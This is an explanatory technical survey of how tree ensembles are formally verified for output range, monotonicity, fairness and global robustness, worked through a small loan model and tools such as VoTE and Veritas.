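# Verifying global properties of tree ensembles: output range, monotonicity, fairness and global robustness

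## Tree ensembles, regions and four kinds of global question

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. The two common kinds are random forests, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, and gradient-boosted trees, which date from a paper Jerome Friedman published the same year. Gradient-boosted trees later spread through software such as XGBoost. Both kinds suit tabular data, in which a fixed list of features describes each applicant, patient or building site. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists banking, healthcare, water engineering and telecommunications among the uses of tree ensembles.

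Formal verification of a tree ensemble means proving, from the structure of the trees, that a statement about the model's output is true for every possible input. For example, a lender might want to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, or that gender alone never changes a decision. These statements are called global properties. Most research on verifying tree ensembles has dealt with local robustness, a narrower property that holds when small changes to one input leave the decision the same.

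### From trees to a decision

A decision tree consists of internal nodes and leaves. In the trees that standard software builds, each internal node compares one feature with a constant, called the threshold, as in "income below 50". An input starts at the root, moves to one child node if the comparison is true and to the other if it is false, and ends at a leaf. The number stored at that leaf is the tree's output.

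A boosted ensemble adds these numbers up. With m trees, the score of an input x is

f(x) = T1(x) + T2(x) + … + Tm(x).

For a model with two classes, the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so the decision depends only on the score's sign. A random forest averages the trees' outputs instead. Its leaves usually hold probabilities already, and the model predicts the positive class when the average exceeds 0.5.

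Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, while a forest trains each tree on a random part of the data. Verification begins after training, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, treat both as a sum of trees followed by a final step, which for a forest is division by the number of trees. Subtracting 0.5 from every leaf of a forest makes its decision the sign of a sum as well. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, point out that Breiman's original forests did not sum the outputs of their trees, but forests in the scikit-learn library do average them and so fit the description here.

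### A loan model and its eight regions

The running example is a small boosted model that decides loan applications from three features. Income runs from 0 to 100, debt runs from 0 to 40, and group, a protected attribute, is either 0 or 1. The model has three trees:

- T1 gives −1 if income is below 50, and +1 otherwise.
- T2 gives 0.5 if income is below 50 and debt is below 20, 0.25 if income is 50 or more and debt is below 20, and −0.5 if debt is 20 or more.
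- T3 gives +0.3 for group 0 and −0.7 for group 1.

A positive score means approval. The table lists every score the model can produce.

| Income | Debt | Group | T1 | T2 | T3 | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 | below 20 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | reject |
| below 50 | 20 or more | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.23 | reject |
| 50 or more | below 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.55 | 0.82 | approve |
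| 50 or more | 20 or more | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.69 | approve |
| below 50 | below 20 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0.23 | reject |
| below 50 | 20 or more | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 0.10 | reject |
| 50 or more | below 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.7 | 0.55 | 0.63 | approve |
| 50 or more | 20 or more | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.45 | reject |

Each row is a region, which is a box of inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree. Incomes of 51 and 99 lead to the same score if debt and group are the same, because no threshold lies between them. The trees have two, three and two leaves, which would allow twelve combinations, but four are contradictory. No applicant can reach both the T1 leaf for incomes below 50 and the T2 leaf for incomes of 50 or more.

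Larger ensembles have the same structure. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, with one interval per feature, and a region is the overlap of one box from each tree. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) states the three facts that verification relies on: the regions cover the whole input space, no two of them overlap, and the output is constant within each. The first two hold because every input follows exactly one path through each tree, and the third holds because the score depends only on the leaves reached.

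A question about infinitely many inputs thus becomes a question about finitely many combinations of leaves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this reduction for local robustness in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. They also proved that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them have a region in common, so a program can check whether a hundred leaves are compatible by comparing them two at a time.

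Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the space by thresholds instead. They record whether an input lies below each threshold in the ensemble, and inputs with the same record always get the same score. The loan model has one threshold per feature, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 records, one for each region. In bigger models, the resulting grid can be finer than necessary, with several cells inside one region.

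The number of regions is finite but can be very large. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that an ensemble of B trees of depth d has up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves. For 100 trees of depth 5, an ordinary size, the limit is 2^500, a number with 151 digits. Excluding contradictory combinations reduces the count, often by a lot, but a full table like the one above is still infeasible for most models in use.

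### Four global properties

In the definitions below, the domain X is the set of inputs under consideration, f(x) is the score of input x, and x_i is the value of its feature i. For the loan model, X contains every combination of an income from 0 to 100, a debt from 0 to 40 and a group of 0 or 1. The choice of domain matters because a proof applies only to inputs in X.

Output range is the simplest of the four properties. For chosen limits α and β,

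for all x in X: α ≤ f(x) ≤ β.

This means that no input has a score below α or above β. The tightest limits for the loan model are −2.2 and 1.55. Often only part of the domain matters, for example when a lender wants to know the highest possible score for applicants with a debt of 20 or more.

Monotonicity concerns the direction in which a feature moves the score. A model is monotonically increasing in feature j if

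for all x, x′ in X: if x_j ≤ x′_j and x_i = x′_i for every other feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Raising feature j while holding everything else fixed therefore never lowers the score. Reversing the last inequality gives the decreasing version, which a lender might require for debt. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses monotonicity to prevent attackers from making a malicious file look less suspicious by adding harmless-looking content.

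Feature sensitivity asks whether a chosen set of features S can change the decision without any help from the others. In the definition of Ahmad and colleagues, a model is sensitive to S if

there are x, x′ in X such that x_i = x′_i for every feature i outside S, and the decisions for x and x′ differ.

This definition describes a defect, so a lender wants to prove that no such pair exists. When the features in S are protected attributes, the defect is also called causal discrimination. The loan model is sensitive to group. With an income of 60 and a debt of 30, an applicant in group 0 scores 0.8 and gets the loan, while one in group 1 scores −0.2 and does not.

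To exclude close calls, Ahmad and colleagues add a margin p. One input must have a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. The two applicants have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.45, so they count as evidence at a margin of 0.04 but not at 0.1. A related quantity, the score swing, is the largest difference in score that changing only the features in S can cause, whether or not the decision changes.

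Global robustness, finally, concerns small changes to any of the features. Given a tolerance ε_i for each feature,

for all x, x′ in X: if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i, then the decisions for x and x′ are the same.

Almost no useful classifier satisfies this literally. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) points out that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. In the loan model, an applicant in group 0 with a debt of 10 gets different decisions at incomes of 49.9 and 50.1. Practical versions therefore count a change of decision only if the model was confident about at least one of the two inputs.

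### What changes when no input is given

Local robustness uses the same condition as global robustness, but with x fixed in advance. For example, x might be an applicant in group 0 with an income of 80 and a debt of 10, where income and debt can each change by up to 5. Every applicant within that tolerance reaches the same leaf as x in each of the three trees, so the decision cannot change and local robustness holds. If the income is 52 instead, the tolerance includes incomes below 50, where the score is −0.2, so local robustness fails.

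When one input is known, a verifier can discard every leaf that the allowed changes cannot reach, which makes the search much smaller. Global checks cannot narrow the search this way. An output-range check has no starting input. Monotonicity and feature sensitivity compare two inputs, but neither is known beforehand, and the features under study may vary across their whole range, so one input may have an income of 0 and the other an income of 100. Global robustness permits only small changes, but a failure anywhere in the domain refutes it.

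Checking local robustness for each row of a test set gives the percentage of rows that are robust, but not a global guarantee. Chen and colleagues argue in their work on security classifiers that this percentage is informative only while new data resemble the test set, and attackers can deliberately submit inputs that do not.

### One-input and two-input queries

Output range is a one-input query because a single input can refute a claimed bound. For example, one applicant with a score of 2.1 would refute the claim that scores never exceed 2. Monotonicity, feature sensitivity and global robustness are two-input queries. Showing that group affects decisions, or that a higher income lowers the score, requires comparing two applicants. A counterexample pair refutes monotonicity or global robustness, or demonstrates feature sensitivity. Athavale and colleagues use the term 2-safety for properties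 that relate two runs of the same model. Local robustness also involves two inputs, but one is a known constant, so it is a one-input query.

The usual way to handle two inputs is to make a copy of the model for each input and add constraints that link the inputs, such as "same income, same debt". In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) express one-input and two-input queries as one problem, finding the inputs x and x′ that maximise the difference between the outputs of two models, subject to given constraints. Replacing one model with the constant 0 leaves an ordinary one-input maximisation.

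For the loan model, a one-input query involves at most 8 regions and a two-input query at most 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs of regions. Constraints can reduce the number of pairs. If only group may change, the two inputs have the same income and debt, so four comparisons are enough.

### Testing, verifiers and solvers

One failed test refutes a global property, but passing every test does not prove it, because a dataset contains finitely many inputs and the failures may lie in regions where it has none. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example with models that predict lateral spreading, the permanent sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, from data on 7,291 sites in Christchurch. One requirement was that a model should not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face (an open edge such as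 a riverbank) where shaking is below 0.35 g. Only four training observations met these conditions, and none of them had spread. An XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy on test data nevertheless gave a 54% probability of spreading at 2.501 km and 0.33 g.

A verifier found this input. A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property and returns either a proof or a counterexample. It typically negates the property and searches for an input that satisfies the negation. To prove that no applicant with a debt of 20 or more scores above 1, it searches for such an applicant. The highest score among the four relevant regions is 0.8, so the search fails, which proves the property.

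A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that fails, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a quick, sound but incomplete method that adds up the largest leaf value of each tree. For the loan model this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, which proves that no score exceeds 2 but cannot settle whether any score exceeds 1.6. No input can reach the largest leaves of both T1 and T2, because they require incomes on opposite sides of 50, so the true maximum is lower, at 1.55.

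Complete methods can take a very long time. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-hard for tree ensembles, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real models are easier. Some verifiers also report anytime bounds, which are upper and lower limits on the answer that are valid whenever the computation stops.

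Many verifiers translate the trees and the property into constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and they can also maximise or minimise a quantity. Kantchelian and colleagues used one to find the smallest change that alters a decision. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as Z3 in Kumar's study, take a logical formula that contains arithmetic and report whether any values make it true. Pseudo-Boolean solvers accept linear constraints over true-or-false variables, which suits trees because each comparison with a threshold is either true or false.

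With any solver, the proof applies to the model as the verifier encodes it, and small numerical differences between that encoding and the original model can matter. XGBoost stores numbers in 32-bit precision, while SMT solvers calculate exactly. Kumar therefore rounded thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before solving, and ran every counterexample through the original model to confirm that the scores agreed.

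## Finding the highest and lowest score a model can give

For the loan model, adding up the largest leaf value of each tree gives a quick upper bound of 1.8. The true maximum is only 1.55, because no applicant can reach the highest-valued leaves of both T1 and T2. Adding the smallest leaf values gives −1 − 0.5 − 0.7 = −2.2. This lower bound is exact, since an applicant in group 1 with an income of 30 and a debt of 25 reaches all three leaves.

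The calculation visits each leaf once, so it is fast even for a large ensemble, and sometimes it is enough. For example, if every leaf of a random forest holds a probability, the bounds on the average lie between 0 and 1, so the output must too. Boosted trees are harder because their leaves hold positive and negative corrections of no fixed size, and in a model with hundreds of trees, many of the best leaves cannot be reached by the same input. Tighter bounds require tracking which leaves a single input can reach together.

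### Compatible leaves as a graph

In their work on local robustness, Chen and colleagues represented this information as a graph. Every leaf of every tree is a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves of different trees. The loan model has seven nodes and 14 edges. Only two pairs of leaves from different trees lack an edge, and both combine a T1 leaf and a T2 leaf on opposite sides of the income threshold.

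A clique is a set of nodes with an edge between every two of them. A clique that contains one leaf from each tree corresponds to a region, because boxes that overlap pairwise also have a common overlap. For each feature, the box with the highest lower limit overlaps the box with the lowest upper limit, so some value of that feature lies within the limits of every box. The highest score is therefore the largest sum of leaf values among all cliques of this kind.

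Chen and colleagues search for that clique by merging trees. Merging T1 and T2 replaces their leaves with the four compatible pairs, whose sums are −0.5, −1.5, 1.25 and 0.5. The two leaves in each pair overlap in a box, so the program can treat the pair as a single leaf of a larger tree. The highest sum is 1.25, and adding T3's best leaf gives 1.55, the true maximum. In a bigger ensemble, the program merges trees in small groups, then keeps merging the groups level by level. After each level, the sum of the remaining groups' best values is an upper bound on the maximum, and the bound is exact once a single group remains.

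A refinement that needs less computation puts the trees in a fixed order and checks edges only between neighbours. The order T1, T2, T3 also gives 1.55. The order T1, T3, T2 gives 1.8 again, because T1 and T2 are not neighbours.

Merging becomes impractical because the number of compatible combinations multiplies from level to level. Devos and colleagues tested the method, which they call Merge, on robustness questions about a model that predicts forest cover. It took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels and 11 seconds with three. With four, it reached an 8 GiB memory limit before producing any result. Merge also has to complete the last level to produce an actual input with a high score.

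The time needed for an exact answer also depends on the number of features. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues proved that this time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With 100 trees, 32 leaves per tree and four features, n^K is 2^500 and (2Kn)^d is about 1.7 × 10^15. With 40 features, (2Kn)^d exceeds n^K, so the bound is 2^500, which is too large to be useful.

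### Enumerating regions with VoTE

VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, goes through the regions one at a time. It starts with a box covering the whole domain and a sum of 0. In the first tree, it follows a path down to a leaf, cutting the box at each threshold. It adds the leaf's value to the sum and takes the remaining box into the next tree. If a comparison leaves an empty box, VoTE abandons that path. After the last tree, it has a region and an output, which a separate component checks against the requirement. If there is a violation, VoTE stops and reports the counterexample. Otherwise, it returns to the most recent untried branch.

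At each split, VoTE first enters the side that contains fewer inputs, so that it finds empty boxes early. In robustness checks on models that recognise handwritten digits, this order was 5.4 to 12.1 times as fast as always entering the left side first.

Plain enumeration still visits every region, even where the answer is obvious. The quick bound can prevent this if the program applies it partway through. Suppose a lender wants to prove that no loan score exceeds 1.6:

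- With an income below 50, T1 contributes −1. The other two trees can add at most 0.8, so the score is at most −0.2, and the program can dismiss four regions together.
- With an income of 50 or more, T1 contributes 1 and the bound is 1.8. This settles nothing, so the program continues into T2.
- If debt is below 20, the sum becomes 1.25 and the bound 1.55. If debt is 20 or more, the sum is 0.5 and the bound 0.8. Both are below 1.6, which completes the proof.

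The program never enters T3. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had suggested this combination of the quick bound and the enumeration as future work. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) later formalised the VoTE algorithm and extended the tools around it.

In their 2019 case studies, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used enumeration to check two requirements. Every predicted probability had to lie between 0 and 1 (an output-range query), and small amounts of noise around each test sample should not change the prediction (a local robustness check).

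One group of models used six inputs to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. These ensembles had 20 or 25 trees, with depths of 10 to 20 for forests and 5 to 15 for boosted trees. The quick bound was enough to show within fractions of a second that all forests passed the range check. It was too loose for the boosted models, and enumeration took between 2 seconds (20 trees of depth 5) and 8,750 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours (25 trees of depth 15). At every depth, going from 20 to 25 trees at least tripled the time. The boosted classifiers were certain to pass because their final step always produces values between 0 and 1, so these runs mainly show how long verification takes.

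Training data also affected how long verification took. Checking the noise requirement took 2,520 seconds on a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20. It took 53,387 seconds on a forest with the same number of trees and maximum depth that was trained on data with 750,000 additional noisy samples. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that many branches in the original forests did not reach the maximum depth, which left fewer combinations to examine.

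The other group of models classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Full enumeration worked for at most four trees of depth 10, and a run with five trees was stopped after 72 hours. The range of the boosted digit models could not be verified at all. With so many pixels, the trees share few features, and therefore few combinations of leaves are contradictory. The noise checks remained possible for up to 300 boosted trees only because they varied one block of 5 × 5 pixels at a time.

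Features shared between trees rule out some combinations of leaves, which shortens an enumeration but makes the quick bound loose. If no two trees shared a feature, every combination of leaves would be possible and the quick bound would be exact.

### Best-first search in Veritas

Veritas, the tool that Devos and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds combinations leaf by leaf as VoTE does, but always continues with the most promising one. A search state is a list of compatible leaves, one from each of the first few trees. Veritas gives each state s the value

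f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the sum of the leaves chosen so far and h(s) is an estimate of what the remaining trees can add. For each remaining tree, h(s) takes the largest leaf value whose box overlaps the state's box. These leaves may conflict with each other, so h(s) can be too high, but it is never too low.

The search keeps a list of open states. It removes the state with the highest f, extends it with every compatible leaf of the next tree and puts the results back on the list. In the loan model it produces these states:

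| Leaves chosen | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| income 50 or more | 1 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| income below 50 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| income 50 or more, debt below 20 | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1.55 |
| income 50 or more, debt 20 or more | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| income 50 or more, debt below 20, group 0 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
| income 50 or more, debt below 20, group 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The best state on the list is now complete, with a score of 1.55. Every other state has a lower f, and extending a state cannot raise its f, so 1.55 is the maximum. The search did not explore incomes below 50 any further. To find the lowest score, Veritas uses the smallest compatible leaf values in h and extends the state with the lowest f.

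The highest f on the list is always an upper bound on the maximum, because the best region descends from some open state. Here it starts at 1.8 and drops to 1.55 after one step. A lower bound requires a complete state, and in a large ensemble the search may take very long to reach one because it keeps returning to short states with optimistic estimates. Veritas also runs a relaxed version of the search, which multiplies h by a factor ε between 0 and 1. This ranks long states higher relative to short ones, so the search soon completes one. The score of that state may be below the maximum, but it is a valid lower bound because a real input achieves it. Veritas then gradually raises ε to search for better inputs.

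In the worst case, Veritas must examine as many combinations as Merge, a number that grows exponentially with the number of trees. But Veritas works in small steps, so a user can stop it after 10 seconds or 10 minutes and get the best bounds found so far, whereas Merge produces new bounds only when it finishes a level.

### Checking a rule on part of the domain

Many requirements concern only some inputs. A bank might require its model to approve a loan for every applicant under 25 with no debt. These applicants form a box of inputs, with age below 25 and debt equal to 0. If the lowest score in that box is positive, the model meets the requirement.

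The algorithms need almost no change when the inputs are restricted to a box. Chen and colleagues note that theirs works for any box once the program removes the leaves that do not overlap it. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives the example of a question about men aged 32 or older. If a node compares age with 23, the branch for younger people is irrelevant, so the program can delete it and everything below it.

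The loan model satisfies the rule that nobody with an income below 50 gets a loan. Restricting the income to this range excludes one leaf in T1 and one in T2. The largest remaining values in the trees are −1, 0.5 and 0.3, so the highest possible score is −0.2. The opposite rule, that everyone with an income of 50 or more gets a loan, fails because applicants in group 1 with a debt of 20 or more get the lowest score in that range, 1 − 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. In both cases the quick bound is exact because the income restriction removes the leaves that conflicted.

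Kumar checked rules of this kind in 2026 on the earthquake models described earlier. Under one rule, a model should not predict lateral spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The SMT solver Z3 found a violation within a second in the XGBoost model, which had 100 trees of depth 5 and 2,380 leaves in total. The model gave a 52% probability of spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.001 m. A solver that only has to find some violation need not find the worst one, and elsewhere in the study the same model gives 91% at a depth of 5.65 m. Maximising the score over the restricted domain would show how badly a rule fails.

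Kumar's timings are recent, but they come from an easy setting with only four features. Speed also depended on the type of model. For one explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up functions of one or two features at a time, the query about sites far from a free face with weak shaking took 1,331 seconds.

Range queries can also expose problems in the data. Devos and colleagues used Veritas on a model with 100 trees of depth 4 that estimates the probability that a shot in football results in a goal. They restricted the position to outside the penalty area and generated 200 shots with the highest probabilities. Many were directly in front of the goal, as expected, but others were next to the corner flags. The data contained only 11 shots from within 5 m of a corner, and 8 of them were goals. The people who labelled the matches probably recorded a kick from there as a pass or cross unless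 it led to a goal or a save.

A high score may also belong to an input that cannot exist. Software often represents a category with several true-or-false features, exactly one of which should be true. The trees do not enforce this rule, so an unrestricted search can combine leaves that require, for example, an action to be both a pass and a shot. The resulting maximum is correct for the mathematical domain but is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. The rule cannot be expressed as a box, which limits each feature to its own range, so the search needs an additional test that rejects impossible combinations.

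Some versions of Veritas accept only boxes as input constraints. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, worked around this by adding trees to the model. An added tree gives 0 to permitted inputs and a penalty to forbidden ones, large enough that no forbidden input can be the optimum. For a linear condition on whole-number features, their method needs one tree for every forbidden combination of values, so it suits conditions that involve only a few features.

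### How often the search finds the exact maximum

Devos and colleagues tested range queries on a larger scale in the 2020 version of their paper. For each of four datasets they generated 2,160 problems. Each problem was to find the highest score a boosted model can give when its features are restricted to random intervals. The intervals left 10% of the leaves reachable in the easiest problems and nearly all of them in the hardest. The results cover models with 25 to 200 trees of depth 3 to 8, with limits of 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem.

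The table shows the percentage of problems for which Veritas found the exact maximum. The columns for depth combine all ensemble sizes, and the columns for the number of trees combine all depths.

| Dataset | Features | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 8 | 25 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 54 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 50.8 | 100.0 | 46.4 |
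| Higgs (particle physics) | 33 | 78.3 | 36.9 | 7.5 | 74.7 | 13.6 |
| Allstate (insurance claims) | 130 | 68.1 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 85.8 | 10.0 |

Deeper trees and larger ensembles made an exact answer less likely. The number of features predicted difficulty less well, since the Higgs models were harder than the Covertype models despite having fewer features. Depending on the dataset, Veritas solved between 32% (Allstate) and 96% (California housing) of all problems exactly, while Merge solved between 6% and 35%.

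When a search ended without an exact answer, Devos and colleagues measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds as a fraction of the upper bound. For Veritas, the gap was at most 50% in more than 95% of cases on three datasets and in 69% of cases on Higgs, and it tended to widen with deeper trees and with more trees. Merge achieved a gap that small in only 3% to 11% of cases. A 50% gap gives only a rough estimate of the maximum, but the bounds still settle whether any score exceeds a given limit, unless that limit lies between them. For example, bounds of 1 and 2 prove that some score exceeds 0.9 and that none exceeds 2.5, but leave open whether any exceeds 1.5.

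Progress also slows down in large models. The upper bound can fall only after the search has extended every state with a higher f, and deep trees produce a huge number of such states. A separate test left the input unrestricted and used models of up to 400 trees with a limit of 120 seconds. Veritas had tighter bounds than Merge in every case, but for two Allstate models it found no complete input in time and so had no lower bound.

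These experiments compared Veritas only with Merge. The 2021 version by Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MILP, but on local robustness, where the task was to find the distance from a given input to the nearest one with a different decision. Veritas was 13 to 1,828 times as fast as MILP on six of seven datasets and slower on the seventh. However, MILP gave exact distances, while Veritas gave lower bounds that averaged 85.5% to 99.5% of them. The speed advantage may also differ for range queries, where many more leaves remain reachable.

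An MILP solver also produces bounds while it runs, but in these experiments they stayed loose until shortly before the end. The runs took a total of 114 hours, and stopping each one once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. MILP's intermediate bounds are therefore of little use to someone with a strict time limit, though the solver is still useful when the exact value is needed.

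Jain and colleagues later compared Veritas with general-purpose solvers on a different task, verifying tree ensembles that choose actions for robots and logistics systems. Their procedure repeatedly checks whether any state within given limits leads the model to choose a particular action. It was slower with Z3 or the MILP solver Gurobi than with Veritas on all but the smallest problems.

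## Checking monotonicity

Monotonicity means that increasing an input never moves the score in the wrong direction. Lenders expect it for income because rejecting someone for earning more would be hard to justify. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support as areas where regulation imposes monotonicity. According to Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, banks also face less direct pressure because they must justify their models' decisions to customers and supervisors, which is easier if more debt always means more risk. In engineering, the requirement can come from physics. For example, stronger shaking should not lower the predicted chance of ground failure.

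A model can violate monotonicity even if its training data do not. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five loan applicants, among whom a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree that fits all five still lowers the loan from high to medium when the contract length rises from 9 to 10 at an income of 30.

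In other cases, the training data themselves contradict the expected trend. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained an XGBoost model on 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether bladder cancer would return. The model often assigned a lower risk to a higher tumour stage. In the trial, the cancer had returned in 45.1% of patients at the lowest stage but only 28.4% at the next, probably because doctors treated advanced tumours more aggressively. The model could therefore mislead a clinic that treats patients differently.

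### Monotone scores and monotone decisions

If the score never falls as income rises, a higher income can never turn an approval into a rejection. But the score can also fall without turning any approval into a rejection. For example, if the loan model had a fourth tree that subtracted 0.1 at incomes of 80 or more, the score would drop at 80 but every decision would stay the same. That drop may be acceptable to a lender that only approves or rejects, but not to one that also uses the score to set interest rates.

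*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) checks whether the decision is monotonic in Bayesian networks rather than tree ensembles. In its loan example, the decision may change only once as the credit score rises. The check uses three copies of the model with increasing values of the feature and looks for a decision that changes and then changes back. If the required direction is known in advance, two copies are enough, because an approved applicant and a rejected applicant with a higher credit score, but otherwise identical, prove a violation.

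Sharma and Wehrheim also define strong monotonicity, which lets all other features change at the same time. Taken literally, this means predictions can't depend on those features. For example, if a model is strongly monotone in income, any two applicants with equal incomes must get the same prediction. The tests below check the usual version, in which the other features stay fixed.

### Testing each tree separately

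A sum of increasing functions is increasing, so a simple test is to check each tree separately. If two inputs x and x′ differ only in feature j, with x_j < x′_j, and T(x) ≤ T(x′) for every tree T, then adding up the trees gives f(x) ≤ f(x′). The same holds for the average in a random forest.

To check a single tree, a program compares its leaves in pairs. Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction Rule Reshaping* that a pair matters only if the two leaves' boxes overlap in every feature other than j, because otherwise changing feature j alone cannot move an input from one leaf to the other. In each such pair, the leaf with the higher range of feature j must have at least as high a value as the other leaf. A tree with 32 leaves has 496 pairs, so 100 such trees require at most 49,600 comparisons.

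This test is enough to show that the loan model's score never rises with debt. T1 and T3 do not use debt, and T2 falls from 0.5 or 0.25 to −0.5 when debt reaches 20.

The per-tree test fails for income because, at debts below 20, T2 falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as income passes 50. But T1 rises by 2 there, so the total goes up by 1.75. At higher debts, T2 does not change and the total goes up by 2. The model is therefore monotone in income although one of its trees is not, which shows that the per-tree test is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. Boosting can easily produce such trees, because a later tree may subtract part of what an earlier one added.

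### An exact test with one query per threshold

An exact test has to consider the trees together, but it does not need to compare every pair of values of feature j. The thresholds on feature j divide its range into intervals, and the score is constant within each interval while the other features stay fixed. Moving from a low interval to a high one crosses the thresholds between them one by one, and the total change in score is the sum of the changes at each crossing. If no single crossing lowers the score, a longer move cannot lower it either. If a crossing does, the inputs on either side of it are a counterexample. Chipman, George and colleagues (2016), in *High-dimensional nonparametric monotone function estimation using BART*, use the same idea within a single tree, comparing each leaf only with its neighbours.

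For a threshold t, let x⁻ be the input x with feature j set just below t, and x⁺ the same input with feature j set to t. No other threshold on feature j lies between the two values. The change in score is

D_t(x) = f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) = [T1(x⁺) − T1(x⁻)] + … + [Tm(x⁺) − Tm(x⁻)].

Only trees that split on feature j at t can contribute to D_t(x), because every other tree sends x⁺ and x⁻ to the same leaf. The model is monotonically increasing in feature j if and only if the minimum of D_t(x) is at least 0 for every threshold t.

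D_t is itself the score of a tree ensemble, the difference ensemble. For each remaining tree, it contains two trees:

- a copy with feature j fixed at t
- a copy with feature j fixed just below t and the sign of every leaf value reversed

Fixing feature j removes all nodes that test it, so both copies depend only on the other features. This reduces the two-input question to one minimum-score query per threshold, which a search such as Veritas can answer. A threshold passes if the lower bound on the minimum is 0 or more, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

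In the loan model, income has one threshold, at 50. When income rises past it, T1 adds 2 to the score, T2 subtracts 0.25 at debts below 20 and changes nothing at higher debts, and T3's output stays the same. The smallest total change is therefore 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, which is positive and proves that the score rises with income.

T1 can offset the fall in T2 only because both trees split at the same income. Suppose T2 used a threshold of 55 instead. An applicant in group 0 with a debt of 10 would score 1.8 at an income of 54 but 1.55 at an income of 56, because T1 already rises at 50, so the model would no longer be monotone. When only one tree uses a threshold, any fall in that tree at the threshold also lowers the total. The exact test can therefore accept a model that fails the per-tree test only if trees share thresholds. This is likely when a feature has few possible values, or when the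 training software chooses thresholds from a short list of candidates.

The derivation assumes that every interval between two thresholds contains a permitted value. If income must be a whole number and the trees use thresholds of 50.2 and 50.7, no applicant's income falls between them, and the program should treat them as a single crossing. The number of queries grows only with the number of thresholds, but each query can be hard to solve when the trees are deep.

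The alternative is to run the usual two-copy query on the whole model. In their 2020 work on potential instances, Devos and colleagues used an SMT solver to search for two inputs that differ only in feature j, with x_j < x′_j and f(x) > f(x′). They proved monotonicity this way for XGBoost models of at most 50 trees, trained with monotone constraints on a small synthetic dataset.

### Four rules for predicting lateral spreading

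Kumar's study of lateral spreading compares the two-copy query with the per-tree test on the same model. It covers four specifications, including the groundwater rule (A) and the distance rule (C) from the earlier examples:

- **A:** No predicted spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
- **B:** A higher peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking, never lowers the score.
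- **C:** No predicted spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face where the peak acceleration is below 0.35 g.
- **D:** The model obeys rule C at least on nearly flat ground, with a slope below 0.1%.

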